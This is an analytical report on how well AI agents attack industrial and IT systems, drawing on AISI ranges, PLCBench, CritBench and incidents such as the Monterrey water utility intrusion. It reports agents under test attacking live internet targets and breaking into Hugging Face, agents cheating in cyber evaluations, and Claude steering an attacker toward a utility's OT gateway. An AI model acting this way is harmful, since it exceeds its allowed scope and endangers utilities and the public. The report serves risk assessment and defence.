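Evaluators often test these skills one at a time with capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, sorts its challenges by the experience a person would need. AISI reports that models could do apprentice-level tasks (less than a year of experience) in 2023 and started completing expert-level tasks (typically ten years or more) in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

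A success rate depends on which tasks the evaluators chose, so AISI also expresses results as a length of time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the 80% time horizon as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in the test.

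Evaluators find the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. The usual form is *p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*m*)^*b*), where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *m* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *t* = *m*/4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1, a model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of one hour.

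In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon grows almost sixfold in a year at the faster rate, compared with less than threefold at the slower one. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures horizons on software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it was too early to tell whether a faster trend had begun.

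AISI gave each model at most 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap keeps old and new results comparable, but it also stops some agents before they have finished. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because fitting the curve requires tasks on which the model starts to fail. Even with the cap, the test has hardly any such tasks for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

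The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. If the experts overestimated every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. An error confined to the long tasks would distort the doubling time, because those tasks affect the newest models' horizons most.

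### Two simulated networks

An agent that can do each step of an intrusion may still fail to complete the whole. If it had a 95% chance of getting through each of 32 steps and could never retry, it would finish only 19% of its attempts (0.95^32). Agents can retry, so their success depends a lot on whether they notice that a step has failed and can think of something else to try. Capture-the-flag challenges test little of this. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that AISI began building cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent can attempt an attack of many steps, partly because the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic.

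The Last Ones is a range that simulates a company's office network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

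Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from the difference between 3 and 6, because two versions with the same true success rate would differ by that much roughly one time in four. The change from no completions to several, across three tests, is harder to explain by chance.

Cooling Tower, the second range, has seven steps that lead through IT systems to a simulated industrial control system. The best models released up to February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested couldn't finish the range either. The newer checkpoint was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

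AISI noted that the first version got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, so its failure does not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking OT. An agent must get through the IT part before it can attempt the industrial part, so a model that rarely does so will almost never finish the range, however good it is at attacking industrial equipment.

In the later success, *pq* was about 0.3, so *q* must have been at least about 0.3, because *p* can't exceed 1. If the agent got through the IT part only half the time, *q* would be about 0.6. At least one version of Mythos Preview could therefore complete the industrial steps that AISI had built fairly often once it reached them. But this doesn't show that the model's OT skill improved between April and May. Better IT skills could account for the whole change, since the earlier version may have had the same OT skill but never reached the steps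 that required it.

Finishing the range is also much easier than preparing an attack for a particular plant. AISI designed the range to have a solution, and an agent can find it by trial and error. An attack on a real waterworks may not be possible, and the float switch on the village tank would stop many attacks that seem workable from the controller's side.

The IT bottleneck helped defenders, regardless of what it showed about OT, because an agent that gets stuck in the office network can't reach the pumps unless they are connected directly to the internet. The May result means that operators can no longer count on this if their office network is as weak as the one on the range.

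### Results depend on the computing budget

Agents do better when they can use more tokens, because they can plan at greater length, check their work and recover from mistakes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in early 2026, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling.

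Older models gained less from a large token budget, as many plateaued and then mostly wasted the extra tokens. Models from November 2025 onwards could make use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later study of the same effect, found that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million.

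A cap also distorts the time horizon, because tasks that take a person longer also take an agent more tokens. The agent runs out on the longest tasks first, and these determine a strong model's horizon. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 4.7-month figure therefore partly reflects the cap.

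Newer models did better on average, but on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, they did worse than their predecessors. Extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit and seeing what happens. AISI found no such benefit on a set of health questions, where every model levelled off within its usual computing budget. An intruder at a plant may fall between these two cases. They can tell whether a login worked, but after changing a setpoint on a slow process they may wait an hour to see the effect, and the sensors may not show it at all.

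With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At a success rate of 3 in 10, each success costs a little over three times as much as one attempt. Even if an attempt cost $100, a criminal group and most individuals could easily afford it.

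### Attacks on real software

AISI's ranges contain planted weaknesses, while Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the model a security objective on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw. Some objectives require finding a zero-day, a vulnerability that the product's makers don't yet know about. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

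GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The ratings are predictions, and they don't seem very accurate in the middle of the scale, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The ratings may be more accurate at the top, as neither model solved any challenge rated elite.

The zero-days are probably the more important finding. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran code with the database server's privileges. It did something similar to a common browser's engine, though Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. Finding and exploiting these flaws requires original research on products that many people have already searched. OpenAI had also seen signs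 of a large advance, and in August its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level.

A second set of tests covered longer operations. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes scenarios based on real incidents, with simulated employees who may fall for a false story and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, but outsiders can't judge how realistic the monitoring is.

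On short tasks about avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra, the newer model, was far better at finding flaws and completing operations but hardly any better at hiding. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI worked with Irregular on the evaluation, which is a reason for some caution about the more reassuring findings. However, Irregular also concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

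### A network with better defences

Three months later, GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a hardened simulated network, on every attempt. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company's office and research network rather than a power plant. AISI's May result appears to be the latest it has published on an industrial range.

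Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network in three separate parts (corporate, management and research), with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, and automatic protection software on its machines. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The agent started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

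GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI reports that the agents formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI says it had not seen these behaviours on its earlier ranges.

An error in the range's router settings made the task easier than AISI had intended, by letting the agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the outside. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The success rates are still impressive, but they apply to an attacker who is already past the outer defences. The router error may also explain much of the apparent conflict with Irregular, whose hardened targets presumably didn't have it.

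### What carries over to a plant

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower ranges had no defenders. Agents on them started with access to the network and weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automatic protection, but nobody watched the network or responded to attacks. An agent on any of these ranges can fail many times and lose only tokens and time.

This makes it hard to turn a score into a chance of success against a utility. On Cooling Tower, an attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would have an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five independent attempts. On a network with competent monitoring, the first failure might lead the defenders to close the route and change the passwords, making the other four attempts much less likely to succeed. On an industrial network, a careless search can also make a controller stop responding, which operators notice.

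How much the lack of defenders on a test range matters depends on the plant. A large power company can pay people to watch its networks at night, so scores on undefended ranges probably greatly overstate how well a model would do against it. A small water utility with almost no security budget may have nobody watching, so an undefended range represents it more accurately. The difficulty of gaining a foothold also varies. Getting in may be the hardest part of attacking a well-protected plant, but the attackers who reached exposed controllers in Poland and the United States had little to get past.

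Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the simulated Zero Energy network may be more secure than many companies' real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. He also says the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. The test doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models either, because AISI had disabled their safeguards. However, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 4 to 7 months on AISI's cyber tests.

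Some scores may also reflect shortcuts. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that exploits a flaw in a test hasn't necessarily shown the skill the test was designed to measure. This matters less for judging misuse than it would in an exam, because an attacker can use any way in that the agent finds. But a shortcut that exists only because of how a simulation was built won't exist at a real plant.

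Agents under test have already acted against real systems, most clearly in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs targeted people and organisations on the live internet that month, and one tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. OpenAI treats this incident as separate from others in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations.

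Speed may matter more than stealth at some plants. The median run on Zero Energy took 15 hours, which would give a plant with a security team time to notice something. But Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in a test on real controllers by the consultancy Booz Allen, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. Few utilities could recognise an intrusion and cut the connection in that time, even with somebody on duty.

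## Turning access to a controller into a physical effect

An intruder who can communicate with a plant's controller can often get it to accept a command, but the machinery may keep running as before. On the village tank, the control program soon reverses an order to stop the pump. If the PLC runs its program ten times a second, the interruption lasts a tenth of a second and leaves the water 0.15 millimetres lower than it would have been.

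The intruder may also change a value that doesn't control anything. Besides the pump command and the two setpoints, a PLC's memory holds values such as the pump's running hours and a copy of the water level for the operator's screen. The PLC would accept a new figure for the running hours, confirm it, and keep filling the tank as before. If the intruder finds a setpoint, the float switch still limits the level. To cause damage, a command has to overcome these obstacles and keep the process in a bad state until something breaks or spills.

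Stuxnet's makers apparently worked out how to turn access to a controller into a physical effect by studying one plant for a long time. An agent might be able to skip some of that study by experimenting on the live process. Zhou and colleagues designed PLCBench, released in August 2026, to measure how often this works.

### Four controllers and four simulated processes

The test uses four commercial PLCs from different makers, each connected to a simulated process that responds to its commands and supplies its sensor readings. Engineers call this hardware in the loop. No equipment can break, but the agent has to work with real controllers that communicate in different ways.

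The simplest process is a single tank whose level the PLC keeps within limits. The second is a heater with temperature control, and the third is a heated tank in which level and temperature affect each other. The last has four connected tanks and two pumps. Each process has a harmful target condition, such as keeping the single tank more than 85% full.

At the start of a run, the agent had a network connection to the PLC and knew its address. It also had a description of the process, the target condition and a limited view of what the process was doing. It did not know which protocol the PLC used, what the control program did, or which location in the PLC's memory controlled which pump or heater. Each run was limited to one hour and 100 actions.

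Before testing any model, Zhou and colleagues left each combination of PLC and process running for an hour without an agent to confirm that it stayed normal. They then ran a script supplied with the right locations to confirm that the target condition was reachable, so an agent's failure can't be explained by the task being impossible.

Five models each attempted all 16 combinations three times, for a total of 240 runs. For each run, a program checked six markers of progress that the agent couldn't see. It used network recordings and the simulation's log, and ignored the agent's claims of success.

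### Where the runs stopped

| Marker | Runs that reached it | Share of runs from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 of 240 | 79.6% |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 | 74.3% |
| Wrote a value that the PLC accepted | 141 | 99.3% |
| Changed a value tied to the process | 137 | 97.2% |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 83.9% |
| Sustained the target condition for 30 seconds | 75 | 65.2% |

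Multiplying the six rates gives the overall success rate, because each numerator cancels the next denominator:

(191/240) × (142/191) × (141/142) × (137/141) × (115/137) × (75/115) = 75/240 = 31.3%

If accepted commands had counted as success, the success rate would have been 58.8% (141 of 240), almost twice the share of runs that sustained the target condition.

Of the 165 failed runs, 98 never read any data from the PLC, and 62 changed a value tied to the process but didn't sustain the target condition. Only five read data but didn't change such a value, since an agent that could read from these PLCs could nearly always write to them as well. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left the controllers writable, so the runs provide little evidence about how easily an agent could get from reading to writing in a plant that restricts who can change values.

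Almost all the early failures happened on two of the four controllers. On the other two, agents read data in 118 of 120 runs. One of the difficult controllers was easy to find, but agents read data from it in only 12 of 60 runs. On the second difficult controller, agents found the service in only 12 of 60 runs, and they read data in all 12. Each protocol appeared on only one controller, so the difficulty could come from the protocol, the device, or both.

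Zhou and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar protocol slows an agent down but doesn't protect the PLC, which still doesn't check whether the agent has permission to access it. They also ran the same processes on a software controller with one common protocol, where all 60 runs changed a value tied to the process. Half of those sustained the target condition, compared with 54.7% on the physical controllers. With easier communication, more agents reached the process, but they were no better at controlling it.

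### GPT-5.5 and the other models

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash matched the five models' average of 31.3%, sustaining the target condition in 15 of its 48 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in 38 (79.2%), Kimi K2.7 in 9, Claude Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. Without GPT-5.5, the average was 19.3% (37 of 192 runs).

GPT-5.5 was also the only model to succeed at least once on all 16 combinations of controller and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only nine of them. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 67% to 92%.

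The gap between GPT-5.5 and the other models is largest in the steps that require engineering knowledge. GPT-5.5 changed a value tied to the process in 40 runs and sustained the target condition in 38 of them. The other models changed such a value in 97 runs and sustained the target condition in 37. Eight of GPT-5.5's ten failures occurred before it had read any data. The best model in this test therefore had little trouble getting from an accepted command to the intended effect. Newer models would probably do at least as well on these processes.

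DeepSeek V4 Pro had the opposite problem. It disturbed the process in 20 of the 23 runs in which it changed a relevant value, but sustained the target condition in only five. Pushing a process out of its normal range for a few seconds takes much less understanding than holding it in a particular state while the control program counteracts the change.

Refusals may explain some of the differences between models, since Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures. But they probably don't explain most of the trouble with reading data. On the controller that was easy to find but hard to read, 40 of the 48 runs that got no data used all 100 allowed actions, so those agents were still trying when they reached the limit.

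### Harder processes and better information

Once an agent had changed a value tied to the process, its chance of success depended on how complicated the process was. Agents sustained the target condition in 25 of 34 such runs on the single tank, 20 of 36 on the heater, 19 of 34 on the heated tank, and only 11 of 33 on the four connected tanks. The four-tank target was to keep one tank more than 85% full while another stayed between 45% and 60%. Each pump feeds two tanks, and the upper tanks drain into the lower ones, so a change meant for one tank also affects others.

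A refinery has far more interacting parts than four tanks, which suggests that success rates would fall further at a large plant. But the four-tank target is unusually precise. An attacker who wanted to do damage would rarely need to keep one tank half full, and could settle for whatever harmful state was easiest to reach. The result is therefore better evidence of how well agents can control a complicated process than of how much damage they could do.

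Zhou and colleagues also tested whether agents do better with more information. They repeated 90 runs on the two easy controllers and the three harder processes, this time showing the agent additional physical measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent changes. The number of runs that sustained the target condition rose from 38 to 57. Among runs that had changed a value tied to the process, the share rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89).

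All of the gain came from the weaker models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 18 of its runs with the limited view and all 18 with the fuller one. The other four models together went from 20 successes in 72 runs with the limited view to 39 with the fuller one. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from one success to six, and Kimi K2.7 from four to ten. Better information made up for some of what these models lacked in engineering ability.

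At a real plant, an intruder could get much of this information from the operators' screens. Access to the SCADA system could therefore let an attacker both send commands and see their effects. That access would help less if the plant had few sensors or the process took hours to respond.

### Files and live devices in a digital substation

CritBench, which Keppler and colleagues published in April 2026, tests AI agents on 81 tasks involving digital electrical substations. Devices in these substations exchange measurements and commands as network messages, whereas older substations use separate wires. In 30 tasks, the agent answers questions about configuration files, and in another 30 it analyses recorded network traffic. In the remaining 21, it acts on a running device emulated in software, for example by opening a circuit breaker or changing a protection setting.

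Keppler and colleagues ran five models with and without a set of purpose-built tools. Without the tools, an agent works mostly from a command line and has to construct industrial messages itself. The tools handle the protocol and return an organised answer. Averaging the five models' scores gives:

| Task type | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files (30 tasks) | 77.5% | 92.8% |
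| Recorded traffic (30 tasks) | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Live device (21 tasks) | 41.0% | 79.4% |

Without the tools, the models were much better at reading a substation's files than at operating a live device. Even GPT-5.1, the strongest of the five, scored 95.7% on the files and 60.1% on the live device. Agents often recognised the right part of the device but tried to overwrite a status reading, which no client can change, instead of the control beside it. Some models also repeated the same actions when a device returned an unfamiliar response or none.

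The tools closed most of this gap. GPT-5.1 reached 98.1% on the live tasks, slightly above its score on the files, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5 went from 25.5% to 82.4%. The smallest model, GPT-5 nano, improved only to 57.2%. The tools helped mostly on the live tasks and the files, and Qwen3.5 did a little worse on recorded traffic with them than without them.

So the models mainly lacked a reliable way to handle the protocols. An experienced engineer might take weeks to write tools for this, but once they are published, others can download and use them without that experience. The low scores without tools are therefore a poor guide to what an agent could do for a well-prepared attacker.

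The paper's overall averages are inconsistent. Its combined score for each model covers all 81 tasks, since weighting the model's separate scores by the 30, 30 and 21 tasks reproduces it. Averaged across the five models, these combined scores rise from 65.3% without the tools to 83.4% with them. Elsewhere, the paper reports a rise from 58.1% to 77.8% without explaining which tasks or runs it includes. It also gives GPT-5.1 an overall score of 86.4%, which may combine the model's runs without the tools (82.5%) and with them (95.1%). The average benefit is 18 to 20 percentage points in either comparison, so the inconsistency doesn't change the conclusion.

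Keppler and colleagues also write that agents did badly on the live tasks with the most serious consequences. That claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's score of 98.1% unless they mainly mean the runs without tools or the weaker models.

Success on CritBench shows less than success on PLCBench, because the scoring program checks whether the emulated device's stored state has changed, and no simulated grid is connected to the device. An agent that "opens a breaker" has reached about the fourth of PLCBench's six markers. On a real grid, the effect would depend on how much current the breaker was carrying and whether other lines could take over the load.

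### Plans that a model only has to write

In October 2026, the security company Frenos announced that leading models could produce workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of attempts. The models did not carry out the plans. According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told each model about the target, the access the attacker already had, the available actions and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and Frenos then used a simulation to check whether the sequence would reach the goal.

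Frenos supplied the list of possible actions, so its test left out much of what made PLCBench difficult. A PLCBench agent had to discover by experiment what it could change and what each change did. The 90% score for planning is consistent with the 31.3% score for acting, and it isn't evidence that models have since become three times as dangerous.

Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that only 576 of the study's 16,980 tests were simulated runs. The others were 13,884 individual decisions and 2,520 complete plans. If each simulated run checked one plan, the simulation covered fewer than a quarter of the plans, and Frenos must have judged the rest another way.

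Only three of the ten models scored near 90% (92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%). Three others scored between 17.9% and 31.9%. Among open-weight models, the best foreign one scored 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) describes the group between 17.9% and 31.9% as the frontier models, whereas Key4biz counts six frontier models, including the top three. Key4biz is probably right, because its six frontier and four open-weight models add up to ten, and Yeni Şafak also describes the top three as leading commercial systems.

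Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison or tell why one group did so much worse. The weaker models may be older or smaller, or they may have refused more often. Yeni Şafak interprets the gap between commercial and open-weight models as a difference in safeguards, but this seems backwards, because better safeguards should make a model refuse more attack plans and so lower its score, and the commercial models scored highest.

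Frenos distinguishes between coverage, the share of attack routes that a model found at least once, and consistency, the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that finds a route in one of five attempts has covered it but is only 20% consistent. Consistency matters more to an attacker who can't tell a good plan from a bad one, and an attacker without a simulator of the target plant probably can't.

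Frenos acknowledged that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. Its announcement also advised utilities on better defences, and Frenos sells security, so it has an interest in the warning. The results are still evidence, but much weaker evidence than PLCBench, because the models are unnamed and outsiders can't check the scoring method. Cook, Stoica and colleagues' *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2026) went beyond planning by having models synthesise attacks for particular conditions and testing them against real PLCs. Zhou and colleagues note, however, that it did not include a process that responded to the controller.

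### What the tests leave out

PLCBench begins after the attacker has reached the controller. That leaves out very little of the attack if the plant's PLC is open to the internet. At a well-separated plant, the agent would first have to get through the office network and the buffer, as on AISI's industrial range, and most attempts might fail there. Multiplying the success rates from the two tests wouldn't give a believable overall rate, because the tests involve different models, networks and controllers.

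Booz Allen tested the whole route in one laboratory, which Help Net Security describes as an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in Virginia with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. Booz Allen gave the models the network boundaries but no engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives, the last by taking control of the arm and moving it.

Some commands failed at first. One controller did not stop when commanded, and a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely, but the models often found another way. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' normal functions, which a skilled engineer could also have used. The test is good evidence that a model can connect the stages of an attack with little guidance, but weaker evidence of how often this would work, because Booz Allen chose the objectives and the published account gives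 no success rate over repeated attempts. Moving an arm is a physical effect but not damage, and a person had to approve each physical action.

None of these results shows an agent defeating an independent safety system. In PLCBench, the protective logic ran on the same controller that the agent could reach. The target conditions also began just below the point where that logic acted. For the single tank, an attack counted as a success above 85%, and the PLC forced the tank to drain at 90%. The village tank has 4-metre walls, so these levels would be 3.4 and 3.6 metres, and an agent could have passed the test without spilling any water. A separate float switch would have limited the level whatever values the agent wrote to the PLC.

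The gap between the normal range and the protective limit still matters because designers usually choose the limit to prevent the worst outcome, such as an overflow, and a process may suffer slower harm below it. PLCBench also found a case that separate limits on single measurements don't cover. In the heated tank, the protective logic responded to a high level by draining the tank but left the heater as it was, and agents kept both level and temperature too high for 30 seconds in 19 runs. Even when protection works, an attacker can still stop production, for example if a safety system prevents injuries by shutting down a refinery. Agents disturbed the process in 115 of the 240 PLCBench runs. In 40 of those 115 they then missed the target condition, but some of these disturbances might have been enough for an attacker who only wanted an outage.

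PLCBench had no operators either. Thirty seconds of extra pumping would raise the level in the village tank by 3 centimetres, and somebody would have 15 minutes after the level passes 3.1 metres to notice and switch the pump off by hand. A fast machine might leave no time for this. Operators also depend on accurate screens, and in one Booz Allen test a model replaced the control-room display. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how quickly a person would have to respond, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 75 successful runs an alert operator would have stopped.

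Other features of the tests may have made the agents' work harder than a real attacker's. PLCBench didn't let them change the control program, whereas the makers of Triton changed the one on a safety controller. It also limited how fast they could send commands and ended each run after an hour. A real intruder could take months, bring stolen drawings, and correct the agent when it went wrong. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The work was for defence, and using Claude made it much faster. But Zhou and colleagues told their agents that the task was achievable and encouraged them to keep trying. An attacker at an unfamiliar plant has no such assurance and may spend weeks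 on an effect that the equipment can't produce.

The largest difference is scale. PLCBench involves one controller and at most four tanks, while a large blackout involves many sites at once. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage, about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers, which comes to 1.35 million customer-hours if each lost power for six hours. GovAI's scenario comes to 16.8 billion person-hours.

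To cause a national blackout, an attacker would have to damage equipment that is slow to replace, or set off a cascade of failures and then keep crews from restoring power. GovAI finds no single technical bottleneck for such an attack and considers the main constraint to be the operation as a whole. A model's better score on one controller would therefore be weak evidence that a national blackout is more likely, but stronger evidence of increased risk to a small waterworks, where one controller may run most of the plant.

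## AI in real attacks on infrastructure

Laboratory tests measure what AI models can do, which may differ from how attackers use them. The clearest public record of attackers using AI against a utility comes from Monterrey, Mexico, where an intruder broke into the water and drainage utility's office network in January 2026. The main account is *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an American industrial security company.

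### The intrusion at the Monterrey water utility

The utility was one target in a campaign against Mexican government bodies that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. In late February, the security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and later asked Dragos to help analyse the part about the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that the material came from servers the attacker controlled. For the whole campaign, it contained 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 commands by the AI, about five per prompt.

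The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write up the results in Spanish. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that OpenAI described its models' role similarly. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* gives OpenAI's models a larger role, quoting a Gambit executive as saying that ChatGPT told the attacker which internal targets to attack next. But "ChatGPT" is in square brackets in the quotation, so he may have meant Claude.

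Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to gather information about it. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker did not ask Claude to look for OT. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which connects OT systems to the office network and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Claude correctly identified the gateway, rated it a valuable target because it might give access to the utility's operations, and recommended trying to get in.

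A single password protected the gateway. Claude read the maker's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated attempts. All the attempts failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data from other systems. Dragos saw no further evidence of a breach of the OT environment. SecurityWeek reported that Dragos found no access to control systems and no sign that the attacker could observe the utility's operations.

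### No new technique, but less time and better targeting

Dragos concludes that the models added no new industrial capability, since the attack relied on publicly known techniques for breaking into office networks, but that they made OT more visible to an attacker already in the office network. Claude identified the gateway within hours of the attacker gaining access. It also wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for exploring networks and collecting passwords, and within two days it turned a basic tool for controlling compromised machines into a professional one. Dragos estimates that AI reduced days or weeks of such work to hours.

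Nobody timed a similar attacker working without AI on the same network, so the estimate rests on Dragos's experience of other intrusions. The estimate is probably right about the programming, because models are best at writing and fixing ordinary code. The time saved in finding the gateway is harder to judge, because a specialist in industrial systems might have immediately recognised the product from its name.

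Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* argues that far more attackers work on IT than on OT, and that AI can direct some of them towards plants. An intruder looking for data to steal might ignore the gateway to a plant's control systems among hundreds of other servers, but a model that has learned from product manuals can recognise it. More people could therefore try to enter control systems, even if none of them becomes better at damaging machinery.

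Everything that happened at Monterrey belonged to the intrusion, the first stage of Assante and Lee's kill chain. Claude recalled what a type of product is for and looked up how people log in to it. It neither needed nor had the chance to work out which pump fills which tank or what the protective systems would do.

The download page also states that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that the AI provided it, which is more than the evidence supports. In *AI in the Breach*, Dragos writes only that the attacker did not demonstrate such knowledge. This weaker claim is safer because the logs record what the attacker typed, and someone can know what a gateway is without telling the model.

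Dragos also describes the route that Claude found as viable, which is generous because the attacker couldn't guess the password at the end of it. Still, the attempt may have failed more because of the utility's password than because of the model's limits. With a weaker password, the same attempt might have given the attacker access to a page that can control equipment. The attacker would then have had to turn that access into a physical effect, which was hard for most of the models in PLCBench. Rahul Powar, who runs the security company Red Sift, said in response to the case that AI lowers the barrier to entry "almost to zero", according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. The case doesn't support that, because the attacker failed at the first industrial login.

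### The August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers

In August 2026, five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by Siemens, the German engineering company. The agencies were the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. The agencies' *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as the sectors that the attackers targeted most.

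The agencies report that the attackers used AI to write and quickly revise scripts that exploit publicly known weaknesses in the controllers. The scripts relied on existing open-source software to communicate with PLCs, and the attackers disguised them as legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers found poorly protected controllers through services that catalogue devices on the internet and that anyone can use without AI.

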